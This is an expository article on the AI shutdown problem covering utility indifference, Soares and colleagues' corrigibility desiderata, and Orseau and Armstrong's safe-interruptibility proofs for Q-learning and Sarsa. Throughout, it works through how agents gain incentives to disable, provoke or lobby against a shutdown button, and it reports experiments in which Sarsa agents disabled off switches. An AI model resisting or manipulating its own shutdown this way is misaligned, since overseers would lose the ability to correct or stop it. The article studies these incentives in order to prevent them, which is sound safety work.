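# Safe Interruptibility and Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning as Answers to Incorrigibility

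## The shutdown problem and utility indifference

A corrigible artificial agent tolerates or assists correction by its operators, including their decision to switch it off, while an incorrigible one resists. Most goals give an agent some reason to resist, because it cannot reach a goal once it is off. Two 2016 proposals try to remove or outweigh that reason. Safe interruptibility, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, addresses how an agent learns, so that operators can interrupt it during training and it still learns to act as though it will not be interrupted. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives the agent the goal of serving human preferences that it does not yet know, so a human's decision to switch it off gives it information about those preferences. Both proposals address a problem that earlier work had stated precisely but solved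 only in part, by adjusting an agent's payoffs so that it would lose nothing by being shut down.

### Agents, rewards and expected value

The vocabulary comes from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that maps its past observations and actions to its next action, or to a probability for each available action. A reward is a number the agent receives for a single step or for a whole course of events. A utility function assigns a number to every complete outcome, and the agent chooses actions to make that number high. When rewards arrive step by step, utility is usually their discounted sum, which multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.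 With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away adds about 3.5 to the sum.

Since outcomes are rarely certain, the agent compares expected values, which weight each possible payoff by its probability. A ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 7. The standard model for decisions over many steps is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on earlier history. An agent that is unsure which world it is in starts with a prior, its probabilities before seeing the evidence, and uses Bayes's rule to calculate a posterior, its probabilities afterwards. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and then sees it land heads, should raise the probability that it is two-headed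 from 1/2 to 2/3.

### The reason to stay switched on

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 if it finishes its task and 0 otherwise. Its operators have an off button, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to their pressing it. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it disables the button, which reduces its reward by 1, it is certain to finish and receives 10 − 1 = 9. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore disables the button, even if it does not value survival for its own sake and is not hostile to its operators. This self-preservation incentive comes entirely from the task. The agent would accept a reduction of up to 3, the probability of a press times the value of the task, to disable the button.

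An agent has less incentive to disable its shutdown button when the reward for doing so is further away. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, disabling the button today is no longer worthwhile once the reward is eleven steps away. An agent that ignored the future entirely would leave the button alone, but it would be of little use for work that takes time.

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. Alexander Turner and colleagues later formalised it, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses their formalisation. Markov decision processes often represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself. A policy that maximises long-run average reward tends to avoid such a state because the agent can't reach any other state from it, and only a rather particular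 reward function would send the agent there.

How much follows from this is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human wishes, and that what serves one goal may set back another. The fact that survival would help with one goal therefore doesn't show that the agent will avoid shutdown, unless we also make assumptions about what else it values and how much. Thorstad is arguing against the strong claim that agents on course for an existential catastrophe would resist a request to stop, and he grants that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. The arithmetic above supports him as far as it goes, since an agent whose aversion to thwarting its operators is worth more than 2 will leave the button alone. But somebody has to give the agent that aversion and make it strong enough for tasks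 worth far more than 10. Whatever agents do by default, designers still need to work out what payoffs would make an agent accept the button being pressed.

### What a corrigible agent would have to do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives informal criteria for a corrigible agent. Such an agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. Shutting down on command is not enough, because the agent must also tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tell the programmers. It must also preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down as it modifies itself or builds new systems, which means that any agent it builds must be corrigible as well.

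One could try to make an agent corrigible by penalising it for lying, blocking the shutdown button, or building another agent without one. Soares and colleagues think this is a poor plan, because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers has reason to look for ways of doing so that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They compare the plan to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They want an agent that never has an incentive to do these things. They are also sceptical of making the agent uncertain about its own utility function, a doubt that bears directly on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

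To get something they can prove theorems about, they shrink correction to its crudest form, a shutdown button. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which is their first attempt at stating their goals and may contain mistakes. They also have a function U_S that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

1. If the programmers press the button, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
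2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to bring the press about in some other way.
4. U gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only in so far as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Apart from this, the agent maximises U_N.

Elliott Thornley later gave a shorter formulation of the shutdown problem, which Thorstad calls a leading one. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad's own version omits the ban on causing the press because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to disaster.

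### A payoff that is too low or too high

Soares and colleagues use a three-step model. The agent takes a first action, and the programmers then either press the button or don't. After observing which they did, the agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The agent assigns probabilities to what it will observe after each possible first action, and it chooses its first action knowing how it will respond to each observation. The problem arises at the first step, when the agent can still change the odds of a press.

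The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. U_S assigns a high value to shutting down and a lower value to anything else. On its own, U_S encodes the same preferences whatever the two values are, as long as shutting down gets the higher one, and an agent that observes a press will shut down. When U_S is combined with U_N, the size of the higher value matters a great deal, because the agent can now compare the world with a press to the world without one.

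Theorem 1 concerns an action that makes a press less likely at some cost, such as deceiving the programmers. There is a threshold ζ such that, if the shutdown payoff lies below ζ, the agent takes that action. The proof supplies a formula:

ζ = v − (p / δ) × χ

Here v is the value of the manipulative action if no press comes, χ is the utility it sacrifices, p is the probability of no press if the agent behaves normally, and δ is the amount by which manipulation raises that probability. In the running example v = 9, χ = 1, p = 0.7 and δ = 0.3, so the threshold is 9 − 0.7/0.3, or about 6.7. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, in which the shutdown payoff is high enough that the agent will sacrifice some utility to make a press more likely.

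Suppose the shutdown payoff is x and the agent can also provoke a button press with certainty, which lowers its payoff by 1. Its three options then compare as follows.

| Shutdown payoff x | Wait: 7 + 0.3x | Disable: 9 | Provoke: x − 1 | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 9 | −1 | disable |
| 5 | 8.5 | 9 | 4 | disable |
| 8 | 9.4 | 9 | 7 | wait |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9 | 9 | wait |
| 12 | 10.6 | 9 | 11 | provoke |

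If x is below about 6.7, the agent disables the button, and if x is above about 11.4, it provokes the press. (The upper figure assumes that the agent bears the penalty for provocation whether or not the button is pressed. In the 2015 model only U_S counts after a press, so an agent certain of success would escape the penalty, and the upper threshold would fall to 10.) The safe band exists only because tampering carries a penalty. The band narrows as the agent finds ways to tamper with a smaller penalty, and if neither act carried one, only x = 10 would leave the agent neutral. Soares and colleagues choose this value for this simple case, and it equals what the agent could have earned had nobody pressed the button.

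Setting the utility of shutdown too high may be more dangerous than setting it too low. An agent that wants to be shut down but cannot reach its own button can get humans to press it by misbehaving, which gives the agent a reason to do harm on purpose. This is the case against Thorstad's amended version of the problem, which would permit an agent to seek its own shutdown.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same pattern in a simulated car factory that an agent runs for 25 steps. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 from then on; an electric car earns 1 throughout. If the agent does not interfere, the public presses the button at the end of the sixth step, but the agent can give up a tenth of a step's output to lobby for a different date. With these rewards it lobbies for delay. Holtman then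 varied the reward for electric cars after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for some delay, and at 2 it stopped lobbying. At 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press, and at 3 it brought the press forward to the end of the third step. The simulated agent predicts its world perfectly, so the runs are calculations more than experiments, but they show how exactly the rewards must balance to remove the incentive to lobby.

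The result does not depend on this way of combining two functions. Thorstad describes a 2024 theorem by Thornley that assumes six conditions on an agent's preferences and foresight. An agent that meets them will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. One condition is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

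### Utility indifference

A designer who knew that the task was worth 10 could set x = 10. In practice nobody knows the value in advance, and it would change during the work. If the task turns out halfway through to be worth 30 and x is still 10, waiting is worth 24 and disabling the button is worth 29, so the agent again has an incentive to disable it. Utility indifference is the proposal to set x from the agent's own expectations, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button.

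The idea is older than the theorems. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard with a finger on a detonator. An ordinary agent that meant to turn against its makers would first deal with the guard. An agent that counted its own destruction as just as good as a successful defection would not bother, since a plan without that step is simpler and less likely to fail. Yet nobody can assign a value to a defection that nobody can define. Armstrong gets round this by correcting averages. Take a chance event X with two results, for instance a quantum measurement, where X = 1 sets off the explosives and X = 0 does not. Sort all possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. Within each group, leave the worlds with X = 0 as they are, and give each world ω with X = 1 the new utility

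v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

where u is the original utility function, U(E₁) the average utility of the group's worlds with X = 1, and U(E₀) that of its worlds with X = 0. Both halves of every group now have the same average. Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before X are the same whatever the probability of an explosion, and the correction requires no understanding of what u contains. He recommends a quantum measurement because the agent cannot come to foresee its result. If the agent learned that X = 0 was impossible, the correction would call for an average over worlds with zero probability, and the calculation would divide zero by zero.

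Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, changes the agent's values instead of giving it the false belief that nobody will ever press the button, which might seem easier. He avoids the false belief because "nobody will ever press the button" is complicated to define in basic terms, and because false beliefs in a very capable system could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. In his design, the button sends a signal down a wire, where a random event almost always lets the signal through but has a minute chance of blocking it. The agent only has to value the two results of that event equally.

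The same device works for a change of goals. Say the agent pursues u, and a signal tells it to pursue v from now on. At the moment of change, its utility becomes v, minus what it expects to gain under v, plus what it would have expected under u had the signal failed. The agent therefore expects neither gain nor loss from the change. Armstrong shows that such an agent acts as a pure maximiser of u before the change and of v after it, and gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change. The proof requires the utilities the agent can produce to be bounded.

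Soares and colleagues build the two corrections into their three-step model. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus an adjustment f that depends on its first action a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have received if nobody had pressed the button, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to provoke one. In the running example, f is 10 − x for an agent that waits, so a press is worth 10 in total whatever x is, and waiting is therefore worth 10. Disabling the button is worth 9. Provoking a press is also worth 9, assuming a small chance that the provocation fails, since the first term would otherwise be undefined. The agent therefore waits. If the task turns out to be worth 30, the adjustment rises accordingly.

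After a press, the agent shuts down, because f does not depend on its last action and so cannot affect that choice. The expected value of any first action is E[U_N | no press; a₁], so the agent will not accept even a small loss in U_N just to change the probability of a press. Until it observes a press, the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser of U_N that is certain there will be no press.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, generalised the technique and separated three uses of it: making a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to rig the event, making an agent act as if an event could never happen, and moving an agent smoothly from one reward to another. Their example is a concert hall robot that hands wristbands at the door to visitors who are old enough to drink. Later, at the bar, it receives a reward of 1 for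 each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the visitors are adults, and a visitor's looks match their age two times in three. Asking for identification reduces the robot's reward by 1. A human checks one visitor in a hundred and deducts 1 for a mistake. Giving wristbands only to people who look old enough yields an expected reward of about 0.5 per visitor, while giving them to everybody yields 0.99, so the robot gives them to everybody. A corrective reward of the same form as f, given between the door and the bar, cancels the reward the robot expects at the bar, and the robot goes back to judging by looks.

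They also prove an equivalence that matters for later work. If an agent cannot influence an event's probability, then an agent that maximises a reward as if the event were impossible behaves exactly like one that has accurate beliefs but receives a fixed reward whenever the event occurs. In both cases, the possibility of the event doesn't affect the agent's choices.

### Where indifference fails

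An agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the shutdown button also doesn't care whether the button works. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to write the control software for heavy machinery on a building site and could make the machines halt safely on a shutdown signal. Suppose that adding the safe halt takes a little extra work, so that the task yields 9.99 with it and 10 without it, and that runaway machines after a press would lower U_S by 1,000. The agent leaves out the safe halt to gain the extra 0.01. The loss of 1,000 doesn't deter it, because the loss also lowers the expectation of U_S that f subtracts, and the two effects cancel. They would still cancel if the loss were a million.

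This violates the fourth desideratum, and Soares and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser before the button is pressed cannot also spend effort on a shutdown that adds nothing to U_N. The agent must trade U_N off against the ability to shut down at some rate, but Soares and colleagues do not know what that rate should be. Giving shutdown absolute priority would also be wrong, since the agent might devote excessive resources to repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

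They credit Armstrong's original version with avoiding this neglect, but its agent acts on what amount to false beliefs. Armstrong acknowledges that his agent may dismantle the button if it needs the raw materials, and that it might build subagents that lack the machinery for changing values. He writes that indifference has to be combined with more active measures. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that an agent would expect neither gain nor loss from deleting its own corrective reward, and they suggest a slight imbalance in the formula to make the correction more stable. Later work has not resolved these concerns. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a naive version can leave the agent a reason to bypass the button, and Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, note that indifferent agents do not prepare for a shutdown order.

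In the other failure, the agent arranges to be shut down when it has bad luck. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. Now suppose it can build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The formula values any first action at the expected U_N given that the button is not pressed. With the arm in place, the button is left unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so building the arm is worth 10, and the agent builds it. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but it makes shutdown coincide with tails, and the adjustment then compensates the agent as if the coin had landed heads.

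Soares and colleagues describe how this could play out on a larger scale. The agent could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in every case but the best. If it had no access to the button, it could commit itself to destructive acts after any disappointment, so that humans would press it. It would also have a reason to interfere with programmers who were inclined to shut it down after what it counts as good news. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, and later work on causal indifference pursued this idea. Armstrong's random event on the wire already helps with the coin. If the arm presses the button on tails and the wire then blocks the signal, the coin still shows tails and the compensation is zero, so the arm is useless. But an indifferent agent will still accept bad gambles, such as a bet that gains 1 if nobody presses the button and loses 1,000 if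 somebody does. Armstrong accepts that, for a tiny gain before a change of goals, his agent would give up anything it may value afterward, and says that indifference requires this.

The model also takes U_S as given. For a program on one computer, shutting down may mean saving its state and cutting the power. An agent halfway through constructing a building is harder to stop. If it gives up control of its machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, and if it has to take everything down first, parts of it must keep running for hours or days.

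Holtman disputes how fundamental the failures are. He attributes part of the negative result to the assumption that the 2015 agent's utility function stands outside the world, where nothing could damage it. An agent whose reward function is a physical thing inside the world has a reason to protect it, including the part that governs shutdown, because a successor with different rewards would do worse by the current ones. By placing the reward function inside the world and adding a correction much like f, Holtman claims to meet all five desiderata, and he proves it for a large class of simulated worlds. The proof doesn't cover every world. In one run, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it will drop the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor then resumes lobbying against the button. The design also needs a button that takes real resources to tamper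 with. In the revised version of the paper, Holtman reports a case from his later work in which an agent provably satisfies every desideratum but is still less corrigible than one would like, so it may be possible to meet all five conditions without that being enough.

### Two ways on from indifference

One response, safe interruptibility, leaves the payoffs alone and hides the interruptions from learning. An agent that learns from experience will learn about its shutdown button if interruptions show up in its data as lost reward. It won't learn this if its learning rule treats the data as though no interruption would come again. This approach is closely related to indifference. Armstrong and O'Rourke count it as a smooth transition in which the policy changes while the reward stays the same. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, describe a similar class of agents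 that behave as if shutdown were certain not to happen.

The alternative is to make the order to stop informative. In every example so far, the agent learned nothing about its task from the press, and the task was worth 10 whether or not the operators had misgivings. But real operators have reasons for pressing the button. Suppose that they press it only when finishing the task would do harm worth −20, and that the chance of this is again 0.3. With a working button, the agent can expect 7, as before. Disabling the button lowers its utility by 1, so it can then expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 0. The agent now has a reason to keep the button working, which indifference could never give it. Thorstad makes the same point against Thornley's theorem, arguing that a request to shut down is a credible sign that carrying on may end badly, and that an agent that treats it as one can come to prefer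 shutdown without any special attitude to buttons. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning formalizes this idea as a game. The approach relies on good human judgement, and Everitt, Lea and Hutter point out that where the human is likely to choose badly, the agent may decide to ignore the command.

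## How safe interruptibility is defined and proved

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) assume that the designers have chosen a correct reward function, and ask how to stop human interventions during training from teaching the agent the wrong behaviour. They introduce the problem with a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. These rewards are correct because the operators care more about the boxes outside. But it rains half the time, and when it rains somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, and the robot earns nothing. Ignoring the step it takes to go out, a trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting, so a robot that learns from its rewards will learn to stay inside.

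The simplest remedy, deleting every training episode in which somebody interrupted the agent, can still leave the agent biased. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a counterexample. An agent chooses between action a, which has an expected reward of 1/3 one step later, and action b, which has an expected reward of 1/2. Action a has two possible outcomes, and the better one is worth 2/3. Suppose the operators interrupt the agent whenever it reaches the worse outcome, and then delete the episode. In the remaining data, a always earns 2/3, so the agent switches from b to a and is interrupted more often than before. The bias persists even if the operators interrupt with a constant probability slightly below 1.

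Utility indifference would instead compensate the agent for whatever an interruption costs it. Orseau and Armstrong leave both the data and the rewards alone.

### Overriding the policy

They propose that an interruption temporarily make the agent follow a policy supplied by the designers, such as stepping back from a cliff edge or stopping all motion. The agent's record shows those actions as if the agent had chosen them itself. In the warehouse, carrying the robot indoors changes the task, because half of all trips now fail whatever the robot does. If the override instead makes the robot drive itself indoors, the task stays the same, and the robot learns only the reward for driving indoors.

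An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I takes the agent's history h, meaning its actions and observations so far, and returns a number between 0 and 1. It might return 1 when an operator has sent a signed digital message, or when the robot is at the edge of a cliff, and 0 otherwise.
- The bound κ_t, also between 0 and 1, limits the probability that a signalled interruption takes effect at time t.
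- The interruption policy π_INT selects the agent's actions while an interruption is in effect.

(Orseau and Armstrong write θ_t for the bound. The letter κ avoids a clash with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where θ describes what the human wants.)

Given any base policy π, these parts define an interruptible policy, INT(π), which chooses action a with probability

INT(π)(a | h) = κ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − κ_t I(h)) π(a | h)

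Suppose the base policy always drives forward, the interruption policy always stops, and κ_t = 0.9. When an operator sends the signal, so that I = 1, the robot stops with probability 0.9 and drives forward with probability 0.1. It chooses independently at each step, so if the signal stays on for three steps, the chance that the robot drives forward all three times is one in a thousand.

Both κ and I describe what happens inside the agent once somebody has pressed the button, not how likely a human is to press it, so Orseau and Armstrong count them as part of the agent rather than its environment. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) accurately describes the approach as defining a corrigible policy instead of a corrigible reward function, and adds that it requires a state space containing neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. Excluding the signals seems stricter than the theorems need,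 because I depends on the agent's observations, which may include the signal. The model does rule out interruptions that change how the world responds to an action, such as carrying the robot indoors.

Designers can make any policy interruptible by applying this formula, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out. But an agent learning under interruption may end up with a different base policy.

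### The definition

An agent that has to learn about its world will make mistakes at first, so Orseau and Armstrong judge it by its long-run behaviour. Because some mistakes in a general environment are permanent, they follow Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) in comparing the agent with the best policy starting from the agent's current situation, rather than with an agent that never made those mistakes. Let V*(h) be the expected discounted reward of the best policy after history h, and V^π(h) that of the agent's policy π. The shortfall at time t is V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t), where h_t is the history so far.

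- A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall tends to zero.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall over the first t steps tends to zero.

In both cases this must hold with probability 1 in every environment of a given class. Suppose an agent's shortfall is 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 at all other steps. It never stops making mistakes, so it fails the strong standard. But after 10,000 steps it has made only 100, an average shortfall of 0.01 per step, and this average tends to 0, so it meets the weak standard. Under both standards, as Lattimore and Hutter note, an agent that walks into an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there.

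Safe interruptibility adapts this comparison to an agent that learns under one policy and might later act under another. The interruptible policy INT(π) generates the history. The definition measures the shortfall at each point in that history as if the interruptions stopped for good and the agent continued with its base policy π. A base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy π_INT, there is a sequence κ_t tending to 1 for which this shortfall tends to zero. The weak version again requires only that the average shortfall tend to zero.

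Under this definition, interruptions can distort what the agent learns for a time, but the distortion must fade. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, summarises the aim as designing agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. The formal definition does not mention seeking or avoiding, but it achieves this aim indirectly, because an agent that acts as well as possible for a future without interruptions gains nothing by changing its behaviour to seek or avoid one.

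"Interruptibility" now often has a broader meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. Orseau and Armstrong's definition covers only what an agent learns when a working override already exists.

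### Why the bound starts below 1 and rises

If κ_t were 1 from the start and the operators interrupted a robot every time it entered a certain corridor, the robot would never take an action of its own there. If the corridor led to the most valuable boxes in the building, the robot might never learn this, and its behaviour could remain suboptimal forever. The bound κ_t therefore has to leave the agent some chance of acting for itself in every situation.

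κ_t also has to tend to 1, because operators want the button to work. Without this condition, κ_t could be set to 0, which leaves the base policy unchanged, and every agent that learns well when left alone would trivially satisfy the definition.

The two demands conflict, and Orseau and Armstrong reconcile them by controlling how fast the bound rises. They consider an agent that explores by chance: with probability ε it picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks the action it currently rates best. On the agent's n-th visit to a state, they set

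ε = c / √n and κ = 1 − c′ / √n

where c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and at most 1. If there are m actions, the probability that the agent escapes interruption and then tries a particular action at random is at least (1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/(mn). The sum of 1/n over all n is infinite, and it follows that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, provided that it can always get from any state to any other. If ε and 1 − κ each shrank like 1/n, the product would shrink like 1/n², whose sum is finite, and the argument would fail.

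With c′ = 1, the agent ignores every interruption on its first visit to a state, obeys 90% of them by its hundredth visit, and obeys 99% by its ten-thousandth. A designer can raise these rates by choosing a smaller c′. With c′ = 0.01, the agent obeys 99% on the first visit and 99.9% on the hundredth, but it learns more slowly because the guaranteed rate of exploration in places where operators always interrupt is a hundred times lower.

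A second schedule depends on the time t instead of on visits, with ε = c / log t and κ = 1 − c′ / log t. With natural logarithms and c′ = 1, κ reaches 0.9 after about 22,000 steps but 0.99 only at step e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether κ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

### An agent that takes interruptions into account

Orseau and Armstrong show what can go wrong using a world with two states, s₁ and s₂, and a discount factor of 0.5. In s₁, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent in s₁, while action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to s₂. In s₂, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. The operators interrupt the agent only in s₂, where they force it to take b.

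Without interruptions, the agent should always take a. It then gets 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If it stays in s₁ and keeps taking b, it gets 0.9 at every step, for a total of 1.8.

Now the operators start to interrupt. An agent that takes a in s₁ earns 1 at once. On the next step, in s₂, it earns 1 with probability 1 − κ and otherwise nothing. Even if it earned the full reward at every step after that, those steps would add only 0.5. Its expected value is therefore at most

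1 + 0.5 × (1 − κ) + 0.5 = 2 − 0.5κ

This is 1.75 when κ = 0.5 and 1.5 when κ = 1. It falls below 1.8 once κ exceeds 0.4, which eventually happens for every sequence of κ that tends to 1.

An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive, interruptions included, therefore stays in s₁ and takes b. Orseau and Armstrong call its base policy int-optimal. Because it never enters s₂, the operators never get to interrupt it. If they stopped interrupting altogether, it would still take b, for a value of 1.8 when 2 was available. The shortfall is 0.2 at every step, so neither it nor its average tends to zero. This proves Theorem 8, that the int-optimal policy is not in general safely interruptible, even in the weak sense.

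Theorem 7 gives the corresponding positive result that, in a known environment, the policy that is optimal without interruptions is safely interruptible in the strong sense, for any κ, I and π_INT. The proof is immediate because this policy is the best one from every history, so its shortfall is always zero. In the example, an agent following this policy keeps going to s₂ and being interrupted, and it receives at most 1.75 when it could have received 1.8. The agent therefore loses reward by being safely interruptible, and in this example it would have to avoid its operators' interruptions to avoid that loss.

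One could use Theorem 7 by training the agent undisturbed until it has found the optimal policy, and only then adding the override. This would work for a fixed task that the agent can learn without supervision. But Orseau and Armstrong are interested in agents that keep learning as their world changes, and that operators need to interrupt while they learn.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe-Sarsa

Two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, behave differently here, although their rules are nearly identical. Each keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), its current estimates of how much discounted reward the agent will get if it takes action a in state s and then continues. Suppose the agent takes a in s, receives reward r, and arrives in s′. Q-learning then updates one entry of the table:

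Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the target in square brackets. Sarsa, whose name spells out the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses a different target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes in s′. Sarsa is on-policy, because it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its lapses. Q-learning is off-policy, because it learns the value of the best policy, whatever the agent does.

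Suppose an agent in the two-state world already has the correct values for the task without interruptions. Both states have value 2, so Q(s₁, a) = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and Q(s₁, b) = 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. In s₂, Q(s₂, a) = 2 and Q(s₂, b) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, whichever state b leads to. The agent takes a in s₁, receives 1 and arrives in s₂, where an interruption makes it take b. With α = 0.1, Q(s₁, a) changes as follows.

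| Algorithm | Value it uses for s₂ | Target | New Q(s₁, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the better action, 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2 |
| Sarsa | the forced action b, 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.95 |
| Safe-Sarsa | the base policy's choice a, 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2 |

Sarsa has lowered the value of the action that led to the interruption. If the other Q-values stay the same, two more interruptions in a row reduce Q(s₁, a) to about 1.86, below the 1.9 for b, and the agent begins to prefer staying in s₁.

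Q-learning still learns from the forced action. When the agent takes b in s₂ and receives nothing, the algorithm correctly learns that b is a poor action there and updates Q(s₂, b). But the target for a in s₁ uses the value of the best action in s₂, even though the interruption kept the agent from taking it. Interruptions therefore change which entries the algorithm updates and how often, but not the values the entries move toward.

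Theorem 14 uses this to prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. It assumes a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and every state reachable from every other. The learning rates for each entry must have an infinite sum, so that the estimates can recover from any starting point, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that random noise dies out. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions, while its own random exploration fades away. The schedules for ε and κ above meet these requirements. Under these assumptions, an older convergence theorem shows that the table tends to the correct values for the uninterrupted task. The base policy eventually chooses the best action by those values, so its shortfall tends to zero.

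By a similar argument, Sarsa's estimates settle instead on the values of the interruptible policy, in which the forced actions count at their full probability. An agent that picks the best action according to these estimates behaves like the int-optimal agent, so in the two-state world it stays in s₁. Sarsa is therefore not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense (Theorem 15).

Safe-Sarsa fixes this with one change, drawing a′ from the base policy instead of using the action the agent took. In the example, the base policy in s₂ nearly always picks a, so the target is nearly always 2. The draw is sometimes b while the agent is still exploring, but less often as ε shrinks. Since the interruption policy no longer appears in the target, Safe-Sarsa converges to the same table of correct values that ordinary Sarsa would reach without interruptions. By Theorem 17, Safe-Sarsa is safely interruptible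 in the strong sense, under the same assumptions as Q-learning.

### Whether off-policy learning is the reason

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, argue that an algorithm's response to interruption depends on whether its learning target refers to the actions the agent chose or to the ones it was made to take. *AI Safety Gridworlds* instead treats off-policy methods as safe and on-policy methods as unsafe, though it allows that a simple modification can sometimes make an on-policy method safe. Langlois and Everitt argue that this division does not predict how an algorithm will respond, and Safe-Sarsa, which they call virtual Sarsa, is their counterexample. They classify it as on-policy because it evaluates the agent's current policy and never takes a maximum over actions, yet it ends up with the same values as Q-learning, which is off-policy.

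The Q-learning result also extends beyond interruptions. The action the agent performs may differ from the one its policy selects for any reason, including intervention by a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to step in. Q-learning still converges to the policy that would be optimal without this interference, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This is not guaranteed in general, because a supervisor might block some actions completely.

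Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in a small grid where a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal, unless the agent first makes a detour to disable its off switch. After training, Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, which searches directly for the policy that collects the most reward. Safe-Sarsa did not fully match the theorem, since individual runs fluctuated between leaving the switch alone and disabling it, probably because the learning rate was fixed instead of shrinking.

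In another grid, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random and it struggles to reach the goal. Here the results were reversed: Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions does so whether an operator or the whisky causes them. The designer has some control over this. If the agent records the move it intended instead of the move it made, the whisky's effect is treated as part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid drinking it.

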